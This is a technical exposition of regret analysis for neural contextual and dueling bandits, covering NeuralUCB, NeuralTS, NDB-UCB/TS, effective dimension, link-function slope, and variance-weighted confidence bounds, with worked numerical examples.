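The last step is to add up the uncertainties. As in the linear case, their squares (each capped at 1) sum to at most 2 log(det V/det λI), but V now has one row for each of the network's p weights. If p took the place of the number of features, the regret bound would be of order p√T. For a network with 21,000 weights, this is smaller than T only after 441 million rounds.

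Zhou and colleagues bound the determinant differently. They first add the features of every arm that the learner could have played, which can only increase the determinant. With G again the matrix of all TK pairs' tangent features, the identity

det(I + GGᵀ/λ) = det(I + GᵀG/λ)

replaces a matrix with p rows by one with TK rows. In the worked example, the learner has made five plays with two features. The 2×2 matrix V has determinant 7.44, and so does the 5×5 matrix of inner products between the five plays, plus the identity.

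In a wide enough network, replacing GᵀG with the kernel matrix H adds at most 1 to the log-determinant. The result is

log(det V/det λI) ≤ d̃ log(1 + TK/λ) + 1,

where the effective dimension is

d̃ = log det(I + H/λ)/log(1 + TK/λ).

A direction that appears in no arm's gradient contributes the same factor λ to det V and det λI, so the factor cancels in their ratio. Extra weights therefore add nothing unless they create new directions in the data. Every other direction contributes log(1 + s/λ), where s is its eigenvalue in H. If all features have length at most 1, then s is at most TK, so after dividing by log(1 + TK/λ), each direction adds at most 1 to d̃. When the features span only d dimensions, d̃ is therefore at most d. The same log-determinant appears in β, so this argument removes p from both d̃ and β.

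The bound does not adapt to the learner's choices, because d̃ covers all TK candidates, not just the T that the learner plays. The argument also does not show that d̃ is small. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that d̃ can grow at least as fast as √T, which would make a bound of order d̃√T useless.

### The two theorems

Both theorems assume that λ0 is positive, that the contexts have length 1 and the doubled form that gives zero initial output, and that the width exceeds a polynomial in T, K, L and 1/λ0, among other quantities. For NeuralUCB, λ must also be at least 1 and at least 1/B². Write D for d̃ log(1 + TK/λ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of NeuralUCB is then at most

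3√(T(D + 2))·[R√(D + 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) + 2√λ·B] + 1,

apart from a training error that shrinks with more gradient steps. As in the linear case, the radius and the sum of uncertainties each contribute a square root of the dimension, so the bound is of order d̃√T up to logarithms. This assumes that B is no larger than about √d̃. If it is larger, the bound is of order B√(d̃T).

If we ignore the training error and set d̃ = 10, λ = 1, B = 2, R = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 with five arms, the bound exceeds T, and is therefore vacuous, for roughly the first 120,000 rounds, even though d̃ is held at 10 throughout.

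For NeuralTS, Zhang and colleagues set ν = B + R√(D + 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) and λ = 1 + 1/T. The main term of their bound is of order

(1 + c)·ν·√(λL·D·T), with c = √(4 log T + 2 log K).

This is again d̃√T up to logarithms, for a fixed depth and a moderate B. The factor 1 + c allows for unusually high or low draws, and is 7.3 for 10,000 rounds and five arms. The proof's bound on each round's expected regret also includes a constant of 44e√π, about 212. These factors are a poor guide to performance. NeuralTS had lower average regret than NeuralUCB on four of six classification datasets, and all the differences were smaller than the reported spread of NeuralUCB's runs.

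A learner could not set ν this way in practice, because d̃ depends on contexts that have not arrived yet. NeuralUCB avoids this problem by using a determinant computed from the data so far. The required network width also depends on the number of rounds T, so the learner must know T in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest restarting the algorithm with a new network whenever the number of rounds reaches a power of two.

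Later work has adapted the same analysis to other problems. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (Moghimi, Jose and Moothedath, 2025) covers rewards that arrive after a random delay, with V updated only when a reward arrives. The delay adds a regret term that grows with d̃^(3/2) and the average delay, but only logarithmically with T. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a bound that depends on the same d̃ and norm bound to an algorithm that selects which of a language model's sampled answers to train on. An ensemble can replace the gradient-based uncertainty, but the bound for this approach in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* is larger by a factor of √d̃.

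### Current gradients and initial gradients

The theorem for linear bandits requires fixed features, but NeuralUCB computes its bonus from the gradients at the current weights. Its matrix V combines gradients taken at different weights, because each past arm contributes the gradient it had when the learner played it. No single linear model has this design matrix, so the theorem does not apply to V directly.

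| Algorithm | Gradient of the arm under consideration | Gradients of past arms in V |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | current | from the round in which the learner played the arm |
| NeuralTS | current | from the same round, after retraining |
| Delayed NeuralUCB (Moghimi and colleagues) | current | from the round in which the reward arrived |
| Neural dueling bandits (Verma and colleagues) | initial | initial |

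The proof therefore applies the theorem to a second matrix, V̄, built from the initial gradients of the same arms. It shows that V and V̄ differ by at most a constant times t^(7/6)·m^(−1/6), up to logarithms and factors that depend on λ and the depth. The bound on the difference between their log-determinants is similar, with t^(5/3) in place of t^(7/6). Both bounds grow with the number of rounds, so the width has to grow with T to keep them small. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound on the gap between the two versions of σ.

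If the gradients change, the bonus can be badly wrong. Suppose training changes arm A's tangent features in the example from (1, 0) to (0, 1) after its four plays. V still has the entries 5 and 1, so A's uncertainty jumps from 0.45 to 1, as if the learner had never played it. Recomputing all past gradients after each update would fix the mismatch but take a lot of computation, and the features would still depend on the observed rewards, which the linear theorem does not allow.

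Gradients at initialization avoid the mismatch, and Verma and colleagues use them for the bonus in their dueling algorithms. However, this bonus ignores anything the network has learned about which arms are alike, and their proof still has to relate the trained network's output to its linearization. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) instead handles the gap between network and kernel by making its regret theorem conditional on a "coupling event" between the two.

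Zhou and colleagues also ran the simpler learner from their proof, NeuralUCB₀, which uses initial gradients for both the estimate and the bonus and has a comparable regret bound. The two algorithms should behave almost identically in the lazy limit, but NeuralUCB did better in the experiments, which used networks with 20 or 100 hidden units. A trained network that explored by occasionally picking an arm at random also did better than the same strategy on fixed tangent features. That strategy has no bonus, so at least part of the trained networks' advantage at these widths must come from estimating rewards better than the linear model in the proof does.

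## Neural dueling bandits: algorithms, theorem and proof

NeuralUCB and NeuralTS fit a network to observed rewards, but a duel reveals only which arm won. Verma and colleagues therefore train the network with a logistic loss on differences between predicted rewards, and compute an uncertainty for each pair of arms instead of each arm. The two resulting algorithms, NDB-UCB and NDB-TS (NDB for neural dueling bandit), differ only in how they choose the second arm.

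### Training the network and choosing a pair

At the start of round t, the learner trains the network on all earlier duels by minimizing

−Σ log μ(h(winner;θ) − h(loser;θ)) + ½ mλ‖θ − θ0‖².

The sum is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the penalty is the one from NeuralUCB. The initial output is again zero for every input, so before the first duel the network predicts that each arm has a 50% chance of beating any other.

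Write φ(x) for the tangent features g(x;θ0)/√m. The design matrix now records differences of tangent features:

V = (λ/κ_μ)I + Σ (φ(x₁) − φ(x₂))(φ(x₁) − φ(x₂))ᵀ,

where the sum runs over past duels. The uncertainty of a pair is w(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖ in V⁻¹, just as in the linear case. NDB-UCB then does the following:

1. Choose as the first arm x₁ the one with the highest estimate h(x;θ_t), where θ_t are the trained weights.
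2. Choose as the second arm x₂ the one with the highest score h(x;θ_t) + β·w(x, x₁).
3. Observe the winner and add the new pair to V.

The multiplier is

β = (1/κ_μ)√(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(λ/κ_μ) + 1.

Verma and colleagues write the bonus as ν_T·σ(x, x₁). Their σ is w multiplied by √(λ/κ_μ), and their ν_T is β divided by the same factor, so the bonus is still β·w.

NDB-UCB first selects the arm it currently estimates to be best, then pairs it with the arm that could most plausibly beat it. This takes less computation than MaxInP, which searches for the most uncertain pair. With 50 arms, MaxInP may have to examine 1,225 pairs, while NDB-UCB compares the other 49 arms with the first.

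The learner can also duel the favorite against itself. The favorite's bonus against itself is zero, so this happens only if every other arm's estimate is below the favorite's by at least that arm's bonus. In that case, if the learner's confidence bounds hold, no other arm is better than the favorite by more than a small linearization error. Including these duels in training would have no effect, because each adds log 2 to the loss whatever the weights are. Verma and colleagues exclude them on the grounds that they would add noise.

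### Why uncertainty belongs to pairs

The outcome of a duel depends only on f(x₁) − f(x₂), so whatever the two arms' tangent features have in common cancels. If a feature has the same value for every arm, duels give no information about its weight. The uncertainty of a single arm, ‖φ(x)‖ in V⁻¹, would then stay high even after the learner had settled every comparison. Since the best arm depends only on comparisons, a bonus based on this uncertainty would reward exploration that doesn't help identify that arm.

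Pair uncertainty can also be written in terms of the kernel. The inner product of two differences is

K(x₁, x₁') − K(x₁, x₂') − K(x₂, x₁') + K(x₂, x₂'),

which measures how much a duel between x₁ and x₂ reveals about one between x₁' and x₂'. As Verma and colleagues note, σ² is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with this kernel on pairs. Two duels can inform each other even if they have no arm in common, provided that the differences point in similar directions.

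The learner may instead play one arm x and see a success, such as a click, with probability μ(f(x)). Each outcome then depends on a single reward, and Verma and colleagues prove an error bound for f(x) itself.

### One round with three arms

Suppose the largest reward gap is 2, which gives κ_μ = 0.105, and let λ = 0.189, so λ/κ_μ = 1.8. The learner has compared arms A and C five times, and A has won four times. With the features in the table below, φ(A) − φ(C) = (0, 1.2, 0), so V is diagonal with entries 1.8, 9 and 1.8.

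In the lazy limit, training the network amounts to a penalized logistic regression on these features. It gives the second feature a weight of 1.0 and leaves the other two at zero. A's estimate is therefore 1.2 above C's, which gives A an estimated 77% chance of beating C. The table uses β = 2.

| Arm | Tangent features | Estimate | Uncertainty against A | Score as second arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
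| A | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| C | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The learner duels A against B. All three arms, A, B and C, share the first feature, so duels give no information about it, and the single-arm uncertainty of A can never fall below 0.60. The uncertainty of A against C is already 0.40 and will go to zero if the learner keeps comparing A with C.

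What happens next, if the same arms return, depends on the winner.

| Winner | New estimates of A, B and C | Next duel |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50, 0.81, −0.50 | B against A |
| A | 0.66, −0.47, −0.66 | A against A |

If A wins, B's score drops to 0.41, and the learner then picks A as its own opponent. Dueling A against itself changes neither the network nor V, so the learner repeats this duel for as long as the same arms return. A single win over B is weak evidence that A is better, so β = 2 is too small to be safe. With δ = 0.05, the β required by the theorem would exceed 24 in this example even if the theorem's d̃ and B were both zero, and the learner would keep testing arm B.

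### The Thompson sampling version

NDB-TS chooses the first arm in the same way. For the second, it draws a number for each arm x from a normal distribution with mean h(x;θ_t) − h(x₁;θ_t) and standard deviation β·w(x, x₁), and plays the arm with the highest draw. The draw for x₁ is always zero, so the algorithm pairs x₁ with itself whenever all the other draws are negative.

In the example with β = 2, before the duel of A and B, the learner would choose A as the second arm 68% of the time, B 26% and C 6%. Rounds in which A duels itself provide no information, but the learner draws new numbers each round and so eventually tries another arm.

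The draws are independent across arms, and their spread depends on the first arm. If the learner instead drew a whole reward function at once, subtracting the first arm's value would shift all the scores equally, so the choice of second arm would not depend on the first. *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* uses this property, called anchor-invariance, to show that Thompson sampling from preferences can match its performance with observed scores. NDB-TS lacks this property, so its analysis cannot rely on it.

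### The confidence theorem and the regret bound

The assumptions are mostly those of NeuralUCB, but the required width also grows with 1/κ_μ, and κ_μ must be positive and smaller than λ.

The confidence theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round for every pair of arms available in that round:

|[f(x) − f(x')] − [h(x;θ_t) − h(x';θ_t)]| ≤ β·w(x, x') + 2ε.

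Here ε is again the linearization error. The bound is tight for pairs of arms that the learner has compared often, directly or through similar pairs, and loose for other pairs.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In the example, the estimated gap between A and C is 1.2, and with β = 24 the margin of error is ±9.6, although no gap can exceed 2. The learner would need about 590 duels between A and C to bring this margin below 1.

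For NDB-UCB, the theorem bounds the average regret over T rounds by

(3/2)·β·√(2c₀Td̃) + 1,

where c₀ ≥ 1 is an upper limit on the squared length of φ(x) − φ(x'). For the two-layer kernel described earlier, the squared length is 3 − 2K(x, x'). It peaks at about 3.12, because the kernel is slightly negative for some nearly opposite inputs, so c₀ = 3.2 is enough in a wide network. Up to logarithms, the regret is of order

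(√d̃/κ_μ + B√(λ/κ_μ))·√(Td̃).

The first term in the bracket comes from the randomness of the duels and the second from the penalty, which biases the estimate toward zero. The factor √(Td̃) comes from summing the pair uncertainties. If B is moderate, the bound is of order d̃√T/κ_μ, which is the linear bound of Saha and Gopalan with d̃ in place of the number of features. The bound is sublinear in T only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T. NDB-TS has a bound of the same order.

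### From the stationarity condition to a confidence ellipsoid

The proof begins with the lemma of Zhou and colleagues, which provides weights θ_f that reproduce every true reward as a linear function of the tangent features. The goal is to show that the trained weights θ_t are close to θ_f in the directions that the duels have covered:

(θ_f − θ_t)ᵀ V (θ_f − θ_t) ≤ β²/m.

With squared loss, the linear model has an explicit solution, so its error can be calculated directly. The logistic loss has no such formula. All that remains is the stationarity condition, which states that the gradient of the loss is zero at θ_t:

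Σ (p̂ − y)(g(x₁;θ_t) − g(x₂;θ_t)) + mλ(θ_t − θ0) = 0.

Here y is 1 if the first arm won the duel and 0 otherwise, and p̂ = μ(h(x₁;θ_t) − h(x₂;θ_t)) is the predicted chance that the first arm wins. In the example, A won 4 of its 5 duels with C, but the fitted model predicts 3.84 wins because of the penalty.

It is easiest to see what follows from this condition if the network is exactly linear. Write u_t = √m(θ_t − θ0) for the trained weights, u_f for the true ones, z for a duel's difference in tangent features, and η = y − μ(u_fᵀz) for the noise in its outcome. The condition can then be rearranged to

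Σ [μ(u_tᵀz) − μ(u_fᵀz)]z + λ(u_t − u_f) = Σ ηz − λu_f.

By the mean value theorem, each bracket on the left equals (u_t − u_f)ᵀz times the slope of μ at some point between the estimated gap and the true one. The left-hand side is therefore a matrix, λI + Σ slope·zzᵀ, applied to the error u_t − u_f. If every slope is at least κ_μ, this matrix is at least κ_μV, which explains why V starts from (λ/κ_μ)I. Taking lengths in V⁻¹ gives

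‖u_t − u_f‖ in V ≤ (1/κ_μ)·(‖Σ ηz‖ in V⁻¹) + B√(λ/κ_μ).

The factor 1/κ_μ enters the theorem here because the learner observes win probabilities, and where μ is nearly flat, a small error in a probability corresponds to a large error in the reward gap.

### Noise and linearization errors

For a duel that the first arm wins with probability p, the noise η is 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss. It averages to zero given everything that happened before, and it never exceeds 1 in size. The martingale inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore applies with R = 1 and bounds the noise term by

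√(log(det V/det V₀) + 2 log(1/δ)) ≤ √(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)),

where V₀ = (λ/κ_μ)I. The two possible values of η are only 1 apart, so R = ½ would also be valid and would halve this part of β.

The proof also does not use the fact that one-sided duels are less noisy. The variance of η is p(1 − p), which equals the slope of μ when μ is the logistic function, so the noise is small where the slope is small. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (Bae and Lee, 2025) uses this to replace the factor 1/κ_μ with 1/√κ_μ.

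A real network is not exactly linear, and this adds two more errors. The stationarity condition contains gradients at the trained weights, while V contains gradients at initialization. The stationarity condition also contains the network's actual outputs, which are not quite linear in the weights. Verma and colleagues replace the gradients first and then the outputs, bounding the change from each step. The contributions to the radius are of order t^(4/3)·m^(−1/6) and t^(7/3)·m^(−1/6), up to logarithms and factors that depend on depth, λ and κ_μ. The required width makes their sum at most 1, which is the last term of β.

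Given the ellipsoid, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the error for a pair by β·w(x, x'). The theorem adds 2ε to cover the linearization error for the two arms whose estimates the learner compares.

### A gap in the slope assumption

The mean value step uses slopes at points between the true gap and the estimated gap. Verma and colleagues define κ_μ as the smallest slope over true gaps only, but an estimated gap can lie outside the range of the true gaps.

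In the example, true gaps never exceed 2, but if A had won all five duels against C, the estimated gap would have been 2.6. If the true gap is 2, the slope in the proof is 0.083, less than κ_μ = 0.105. The inequality that bounds the matrix by κ_μV therefore does not follow from the stated assumption. One way to repair it is to define κ_μ over the estimated gaps too, but this makes κ_μ smaller and the regret bound larger.

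Bae and Lee treat the single-arm problem, in which an arm succeeds or fails, and define the smallest slope over all weight vectors within a fixed distance S of the initial weights. Their trained weights can leave this ball too, so they bound how far the average slope between the estimate and the truth can fall below the slope at the truth. This multiplies the confidence radius by an extra factor of order S².

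### How the selection rule turns uncertainty into regret

Let x⋆ be the best arm of the round. The confidence theorem and the choice of x₂ give

f(x⋆) − f(x₁) ≤ h(x⋆) − h(x₁) + β·w(x⋆, x₁) + 2ε ≤ h(x₂) − h(x₁) + β·w(x₂, x₁) + 2ε,

where h stands for the trained network. The second inequality holds because x₂ had the highest score. Since x₁ had the highest estimate, h(x₂) − h(x₁) is at most zero, so the first arm costs at most β·w(x₁, x₂) + 2ε.

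For the second arm, we add the gap between the two chosen arms:

f(x₁) − f(x₂) ≤ h(x₁) − h(x₂) + β·w(x₁, x₂) + 2ε.

The estimates cancel in the sum, so the second arm's regret is at most 2β·w(x₁, x₂) + 4ε. Averaging the two arms' regret bounds gives the factor of 3/2 in the theorem. For weak regret, the bound on the first arm is enough, so the factor could be 1.

Because x₂ is chosen optimistically, the proof can replace the uncertainty about the best arm, which the learner may never play, with the uncertainty about the pair it does play. The greedy choice of x₁ keeps the difference in estimates from adding to the regret. The regret in a round can therefore be large only if the duel is informative.

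The rest follows the linear proof. Each duel multiplies det V by 1 + w², and the sum of the squared uncertainties is at most 2c₀d̃. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the sum of the uncertainties is then at most √(2c₀Td̃).

For NDB-TS, the second arm need not have the highest possible score, so Verma and colleagues adapt the saturated-arm argument from NeuralTS. An arm is saturated if its reward falls short of the best by more than a certain multiple of its uncertainty against the first arm, x₁. The first arm has no uncertainty against itself, so it is saturated unless it is optimal or very nearly optimal. From round 5 on, the proof gives a positive lower bound on the chance that the second arm is unsaturated, and this bound rises toward 1/(4e√π), or about 5%. The learner therefore can't keep pairing a bad first arm with itself. The expected regret of a round is then at most about 222·(1 + √(2 log(Kt²)))·β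 times the expected pair uncertainty, apart from small terms.

### Whether gradient descent reaches a stationary point

The proof assumes that the stationarity condition holds exactly. Verma and colleagues justify this on the grounds that they train the network by gradient descent on the loss. But the loss is not convex in the weights, and gradient descent normally stops before the gradient is exactly zero. ReLU is also not differentiable at zero, so even a global minimum can lie where the gradient does not exist. The proof does not specify the number of steps or the step size, whereas Zhou and colleagues specified both for squared loss.

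The argument uses only the stationarity condition and the fact that the final loss is no higher than the initial one, so training need not reach a global minimum. The second property keeps θ_t close to θ0, where the linear approximation is accurate.

Bae and Lee supply the missing step for the single-arm problem. They compare gradient descent on the actual loss with gradient descent on the loss of the linearized network, starting both from the same weights. The penalty makes the linearized loss strongly convex, so the linearized run approaches its unique minimum at a known rate. In each step, the distance between the runs shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηmλ, where η is the step size, and then grows slightly because the gradients have changed and the outputs are not quite linear. The shrinkage keeps these additions from building up indefinitely, and the final distance between the runs is of order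 m^(−2/3), up to logarithms and factors that grow with t, while the bound on the distance from θ0 is of order m^(−1/2).

After on the order of TL/λ steps, again up to logarithms, the trained weights are therefore very close to the minimum of the linearized loss, where the stationarity condition holds exactly. NeuralUCB requires the same order of steps, which for 10,000 rounds meant on the order of 20,000 steps per round. Verma and colleagues used 50 steps in their experiments.

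Bae and Lee remark that their results extend to duels but do not write out the proof. This lemma should carry over with different constants, because the gradient of a reward difference is at most twice as long as the gradient of a single reward, and the slope of μ is still at most ¼. The missing proof is therefore probably easy to supply, but only for very wide networks. If the gradients change substantially during training, the two runs move apart, and neither proof shows where gradient descent ends up.

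The proof still works when the loss is modified. In *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, outcomes arrive late, and the learner never sees those that take more than M rounds. Each outcome arrives in time with known probability ρ, so the loss counts a win for the first arm as 1/ρ wins once it arrives and as a loss until then. This makes the counts correct on average, except for the most recent duels. The learner chooses pairs as in NDB-UCB and updates V immediately, since it knows which arms it compared. Pending outcomes add a bias to the stationarity condition, and the regret bound grows by a factor of M/ρ.

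### The effective dimension of duels

The proof needs a bound on log(det V/det V₀) that does not depend on which pairs the learner chooses. As in NeuralUCB, the solution is to include everything it could have chosen. Let H' be the sum of zzᵀ over all pairs of arms in all T rounds, where z is again the difference between the two arms' tangent features. The effective dimension for duels is

d̃ = log det(I + (κ_μ/λ)H').

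It differs in several ways from the definition for observed rewards.

| | Observed rewards (Zhou and colleagues) | Duels (Verma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors included | tangent features of TK arms | differences for TK(K − 1)/2 pairs |
| Width | infinite (the kernel matrix H) | finite |
| Factor inside the determinant | 1/λ | κ_μ/λ |
| Division by log(1 + TK/λ) | yes | no |

The last difference changes the value only by a logarithmic factor, but it means the two dimensions cannot be compared numerically. The factor κ_μ makes the dueling dimension smaller when preferences are one-sided, but this does not compensate for the 1/κ_μ in the regret bound, because κ_μ appears inside a logarithm in the dimension.

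Verma and colleagues expect d̃ to be larger for duels because H' contains many more vectors. With 50 arms, there are 1,225 pairs per round. But the number of vectors is a poor guide, because all these differences come from the same 50 arms. For the arms of one round, with mean tangent features φ̄,

Σ over pairs (φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ))(φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ))ᵀ = K·Σ over arms (φ(xᵢ) − φ̄)(φ(xᵢ) − φ̄)ᵀ.

Using pairs therefore removes whatever the arms of a round have in common, which reduces d̃. It also multiplies the rest by K, which adds at most log K to d̃ for each direction in the data.

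The dueling dimension can be smaller than the single-arm dimension. If the three arms of the example returned in each of 100 rounds, d̃ would be 8.5. Using single arms instead of pairs in the same formula gives 11.1, mainly because this includes the shared first feature. Duels provide no information about that feature, but the learner does not need it to find the best arm.

As with NeuralTS, the learner cannot compute d̃ in advance, so it cannot compute β either. It could instead use log(det V/det V₀), computed from its own duels, much as NeuralUCB does. After the five duels of A and C, this quantity is log 5, or about 1.6. Bae and Lee also build their confidence radius from past data.

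## How saturated preferences enlarge the bound

The regret bound for neural dueling bandits is of order d̃√T/κ_μ, where κ_μ is the smallest slope of the link function, so halving that slope doubles the bound. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at a reward gap of zero and flattens quickly on either side. Duels on the flat part of the curve are saturated, meaning their outcomes are nearly certain and hardly depend on the exact gap. For example, an arm that leads by 5 loses on average 67 of 10,000 duels, and an arm that leads by 6 loses 25. Separating these two loss rates by two standard deviations takes about 1,500 duels, while about 20 are enough to separate a gap of 0 from a gap of 1.

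After n duels between the same two arms, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n·slope). For a gap of Δ, 1/slope is 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ), which grows exponentially with Δ. The last column of the table gives the number of rounds after which the bound from the NDB-UCB theorem falls below the trivial limit of ΔT, using d̃ = 10, λ = 1, B = 2, c₀ = 3.2 and δ = 0.05.

| Largest gap Δ | Better arm wins | 1/κ_μ | Duels for a standard error of 0.5 | Rounds until the bound is informative |
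|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 38 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 | 2.3 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 88,000 | 11 billion |

Verma and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1, which limits the gap to 2, and they describe this as no loss of generality. But dividing all rewards by 5 changes the win rates unless the learner also replaces μ(z) with μ(5z), which is nearly flat at a gap of 2. One of their test functions, 10(xᵀθ)², averages about 5.6 over the inputs they sample. Gaps can be even larger when people compare whole trajectories, because rewards add up over the steps.

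A learner rarely needs to measure a large gap precisely, because a few lopsided duels show which arm is better. But arms share features, so saturated duels can leave an error in a feature's weight that may cause the learner to misjudge a close comparison between two other arms. The factor 1/κ_μ covers the worst case, in which all the learner's evidence comes from the flattest part of the curve.

### Opposite meanings of κ

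Verma and colleagues use κ_μ for the smallest slope, while Bae and Lee define κ as its reciprocal. Bae and Lee's first bound, d̃√(κT), is therefore d̃√(T/κ_μ) in the notation used here. Their second bound, d̃√(T/κ*), has the same form, but 1/κ* is the average slope at the optimal arms, so this bound shrinks rather than grows as the curve gets flatter there.

### Weighting observations by their variance

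Bae and Lee study single arms that succeed or fail. Write z for the tangent features of the arm played, η for the noise in the outcome, and s for the slope of μ at the true reward. Their analysis uses the weighted matrix

Ṽ = λI + Σ s·zzᵀ,

in which an observation counts for less if its outcome was nearly certain. The proof of Verma and colleagues uses the unweighted V instead. Since Ṽ is at least κ_μV, switching to V costs a factor of 1/√κ_μ when the proof bounds the noise, and another 1/√κ_μ when it bounds the error in the weights.

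The factor for the noise is avoidable. Suppose the learner plays an arm with reward 5 a thousand times. It should expect 6.7 failures, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues uses only the fact that the noise never exceeds 1, so it allows for fluctuations of order √1000, or about 32. Bae and Lee prove an inequality of Bernstein type, which also uses the variance of the noise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

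‖Σ ηz‖ in Ṽ⁻¹ ≤ 8√(log(det Ṽ/det λI)·log(4t²/δ)) + (4N/√λ)·log(4t²/δ),

where N is the largest length of z. No factor of 1/√κ_μ appears.

The constants in the new inequality are large, however. With a log-determinant of 10, t = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, its first term alone is 121. The older inequality gives 4/√κ_μ, which is 12 for a largest gap of 2, 49 for a gap of 5 and 594 for a gap of 10. With these values, the new inequality gives a smaller radius only if the largest gap exceeds about 6.8.

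Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, had already proved a Bernstein-type inequality for logistic rewards, but it contains a term proportional to the number of features. With tangent features, that is the number of weights in the network. The term arises because their proof controls a random vector with one coordinate per feature. Bae and Lee instead follow a single number, Z = ‖Σ ηz‖ in Ṽ⁻¹, from round to round. If w is the length of the new z in Ṽ⁻¹ just before the observation, then Z² grows by at most

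2η·(zᵀṼ⁻¹Σηz)/(1 + s·w²) + η²w²/(1 + s·w²),

where the sum and Ṽ cover earlier rounds only. The first term averages to zero given the past, so its running total is a one-dimensional martingale. Freedman's inequality bounds such a total from its variance and its largest possible step. Both depend on how large Z already is, so the proof proceeds by induction, using the bound for earlier rounds to establish it for the next. By the elliptical potential argument, the total variance is at most a multiple of the log-determinant, and so is the expected total of the second term. The number of weights never enters.

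### The two bounds for single arms

NeuralLog-UCB-1 has regret of order d̃√(T/κ_μ) for a fixed radius S, the assumed maximum distance between the true weights and their initial values. In effect, the factors 9.5, 150 and 22,000 are replaced by their square roots, about 3.1, 12 and 148. One factor of 1/√κ_μ remains because the true slopes are unknown, so the algorithm must compute its exploration bonus from the unweighted V. The bound also grows with S², and κ_μ shrinks exponentially as S increases.

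NeuralLog-UCB-2 estimates the slopes instead. It weights each observation by the slope at the network's own estimate, and its regret is of order

d̃√(T·s̄) + d̃²/κ_μ,

again for fixed S and up to logarithms, where s̄ is the average slope at the optimal arms. To first order, the regret of a round is the slope at the played arm times the error in its estimated reward. The remainder is at most the square of this error, and the squares add up to a term that grows only logarithmically with T. If the best arm succeeds 99% of the time in every round, s̄ is 0.0099, and the leading term is a fifth of what it would be at even odds. Bae and Lee also define a Thompson sampling version of this algorithm, but their analysis of it brings back the factor of 1/√κ_μ.

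Part of this improvement comes from Bae and Lee measuring regret in success probability, whereas the dueling bounds measure it in latent reward. If the best arm has reward 10, playing an arm with reward 5 lowers the chance of success by only 0.7 percentage points, but its regret in latent reward is 5.

Results for kernel models have the same form. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (Metelli, Drago and Mussi, 2025) proves a regret bound of order γ_T√(T·s⋆), where γ_T is the information gain and s⋆ is the slope at the best arm. For logistic rewards, *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales* (Akhavan, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the information gain with a smaller, variance-weighted one. However, its leading term grows with the sixth power of one plus the norm bound, compared with the second power in Metelli and colleagues' bound. Both analyses assume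 a fixed kernel, so they would apply to a network only in the lazy limit.

### What carries over to duels

In their remark on duels, Bae and Lee improve the bound of Verma and colleagues from d̃√T/κ_μ to d̃√(T/κ_μ). Most of the missing proof is easy to supply. Their inequality allows any vectors z that depend only on the past, so z can be the difference between two arms' tangent features. The noise in a duel also meets the inequality's conditions, because its variance equals the slope at the true gap. This gives a confidence bound for pairs with 1/√κ_μ in place of 1/κ_μ, which NDB-UCB can use because its selection rule works with any valid confidence bound.

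The remark does not extend the bound for NeuralLog-UCB-2. If each pair were treated as a single arm that "succeeds" when its first member wins, an algorithm that maximizes success would learn to duel the best arm against the worst.

### Close duels near the optimum

When both arms in a duel are nearly optimal, their rewards are nearly equal and the slope is close to 1/4, however large the other gaps are. The single-arm problem lacks this advantage. The gap between the two arms is at most twice the average regret of the round, so if the average regret is 0.5 or less, the gap is at most 1 and the slope is at least 0.197, even if κ_μ is 0.000045. If a learner has sublinear regret, the fraction of its rounds that exceed this regret level goes to zero.

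This suggests that κ_μ need not multiply the leading term, which could be of order d̃√T. This has not been proved for tangent features. A proof would need both a bound on the number of rounds with large gaps and a bonus that accounts for the slopes, since the V of NDB-UCB gives every duel the same weight.

For other reward classes, the corresponding result is a theorem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, report that an earlier algorithm for linear rewards, RCDB-S, already has a leading term without the worst slope. Their own algorithm, SI-CDB, works with any class of reward functions that contains the true one. In each round it does the following:

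1. Find the reward function r₁ in the class with the lowest logistic loss on past duels, and choose the arm a that r₁ ranks highest.
2. Keep every reward function whose loss is within a set margin of the lowest.
3. Choose the second arm b, together with a function r from this set, to maximize 2r(b) − r₁(b) − 2r(a).

Up to a constant, the last expression is the estimated reward of b plus twice the amount by which r raises b's lead over a. If the set is an ellipsoid in a linear model, this amount becomes an exploration bonus for the pair, as in NDB-UCB. The set accounts for saturation because a saturated duel barely changes the loss, so it rules out few reward functions.

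The rule bounds the two arms' combined regret by errors in the estimated gap between them. The proof splits the rounds at an error threshold u. If the errors are at most u, the combined regret and therefore the true gap are at most 3u, and the estimated gaps are at most 4u. The slope in these rounds is at least μ'(4u), which does not depend on the largest gap. Rounds with larger errors can be saturated, but the proof limits their number with a localized eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of duels in which, for each duel, some reward function can fit all earlier duels and still be noticeably wrong about that one, counting only errors on a chosen scale.

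The argument holds only if both arms are good. A learner that always plays the best arm against an arm whose utility is 10 lower has zero weak regret, but all of its duels are saturated.

For linear rewards between −b and b, with d features and b at least 1, the bound is of order

d√(bT) + d²b²/κ_μ².

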